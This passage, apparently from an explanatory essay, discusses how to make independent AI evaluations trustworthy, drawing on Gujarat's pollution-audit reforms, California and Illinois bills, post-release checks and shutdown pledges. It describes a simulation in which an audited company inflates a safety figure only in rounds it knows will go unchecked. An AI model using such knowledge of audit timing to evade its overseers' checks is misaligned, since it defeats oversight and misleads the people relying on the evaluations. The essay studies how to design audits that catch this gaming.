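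Companies have a legitimate reason to want secrecy, because they worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. CNA reports that the pilot's researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. But OpenAI owns the secrets and benefits from a good report, so it is badly placed to decide alone what must stay hidden. A court or a government body could settle disputes about particular cuts. An evaluator could also publish its overall verdict without the evidence, which would protect secrets but require readers to trust the evaluator.

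OpenAI's employees may also hesitate to speak freely. The company recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with METR on its report about the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Thezvi thinks the dismissals could discourage others, but takes no position on whether they were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

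OpenAI stated in 2025 that its payments to outside assessors don't depend on their findings. ITPro gives no payment terms for the new agreements. A fixed fee is better than one tied to the result, but Gujarat's central pool also prevented a plant from hiring someone else after a bad report. An evaluator that wants to return to OpenAI the next year still needs the company's agreement.

An evaluator that hopes to sell itself to a developer also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which counts in favour of Goodfire's independence.

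### Could AI evaluators work under Gujarat's rules?

Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign an approved evaluator to each test. A second evaluator would repeat some of the tests. So far, the only evidence for combining these measures comes from pollution audits, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

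One difference is that AI evaluators are scarcer than auditors were in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. In some areas of AI, perhaps only two or three organisations can do the work. Assigning evaluators at random would still stop developers from dropping one after a bad result, but it could send a specialist in model internals to run a biology test. To avoid this, the public body could group evaluators by skill and then draw at random from the right group.

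Skilled people also need enough time with the material. METR's researchers had six days on site in total for their earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, Mother Jones reports. They acknowledged that these agents have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. A common fund could pay for longer visits and for training more people, but the shortage of skilled people would probably last for years.

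Repeat checks are also harder for AI. Engineers in Gujarat measured the same chemicals with the same methods, so an auditor who agreed with them was probably accurate. Two AI evaluators that agree may both have missed the hazard. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to copy each other's methods, which would increase their shared errors. It may be better to pay evaluators for finding hazards that someone else can reproduce, and to deduct pay for claims that others can't reproduce.

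The extra cost in Gujarat was small. Auditors under the new rules received about 21,000 rupees (\$420) more per audit than plants normally paid, and the repeat checks added to the cost. AI evaluations need expensive experts and computing, but the developers that would pay for them are far richer than a textile plant.

New laws could provide some of these conditions. Illinois is due to begin annual audits in 2028. Gujarat had required annual audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and its auditors still hid most violations. The reliability of the Illinois audits will therefore depend heavily on who appoints and pays the auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of auditors and rules on their conduct. The state could use a register to exclude auditors caught making false reports, but Gujarat already had that power.

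SB 813, another California bill from 2025, originally proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. This protection would encourage more developers to seek outside review, but it would also make a pass more valuable. By the deterrence condition, a test would then have to be stricter or more expensive to keep developers from submitting unsafe systems. If developers could choose among several certifiers, they would also have a reason to choose the most lenient.

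### Checks after release

An evaluator can check a system again once it is on the market, as European authorities do with cars. These checks can catch changes made after the test and hazards that appear only in real use, but their timing has to be unpredictable. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a safety figure in each of 12 rounds while an auditor checks four. In one version, the company knows which rounds the auditor will check, so it reports honestly in those and adds 5 percentage points in the others, and the audits find no discrepancy. When the auditor draws the rounds at random and keeps them secret, the audits detect the inflated figures.

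For example, if an auditor secretly checks four of the 12 rounds, a company that inflates its figures in three rounds has a 75% chance of having at least one of those three checked. The auditor must also collect enough data to detect the inflation. If the reported figure is near 50%, normal variation in a sample of 1,000 cases is about 3 points either way, so an exaggeration of 5 points stands out. In a sample of 100, normal variation is about 10 points, and the same exaggeration passes unnoticed. Burnat and Davidson therefore suggest a minimum sample size and more frequent audits after a suspicious result. Their simulation includes no data on how real companies behave.

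A check has little effect unless someone can act on the result. In the "Paris call" of November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go badly wrong. BetaKit reports that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the agreement, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it. By contrast, a European authority can recall a car even if its maker has signed no pledge.

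An evaluator with the power to withdraw AI systems would also have to guard against false alarms. In the example, 10 of the 820 systems that passed are unsafe. If the evaluator rechecks a random 82 of them with an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first one's, it will catch about one unsafe system and wrongly fail about eight safe ones. Withdrawing a system after a single fail would mostly hurt developers and customers of safe products. If the evaluator withdrew a system only after it also failed another independent test, about half the systems withdrawn would be unsafe. Checking systems that users have complained about would probably do better still, because a larger share of them is likely to be unsafe.

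Withdrawal works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
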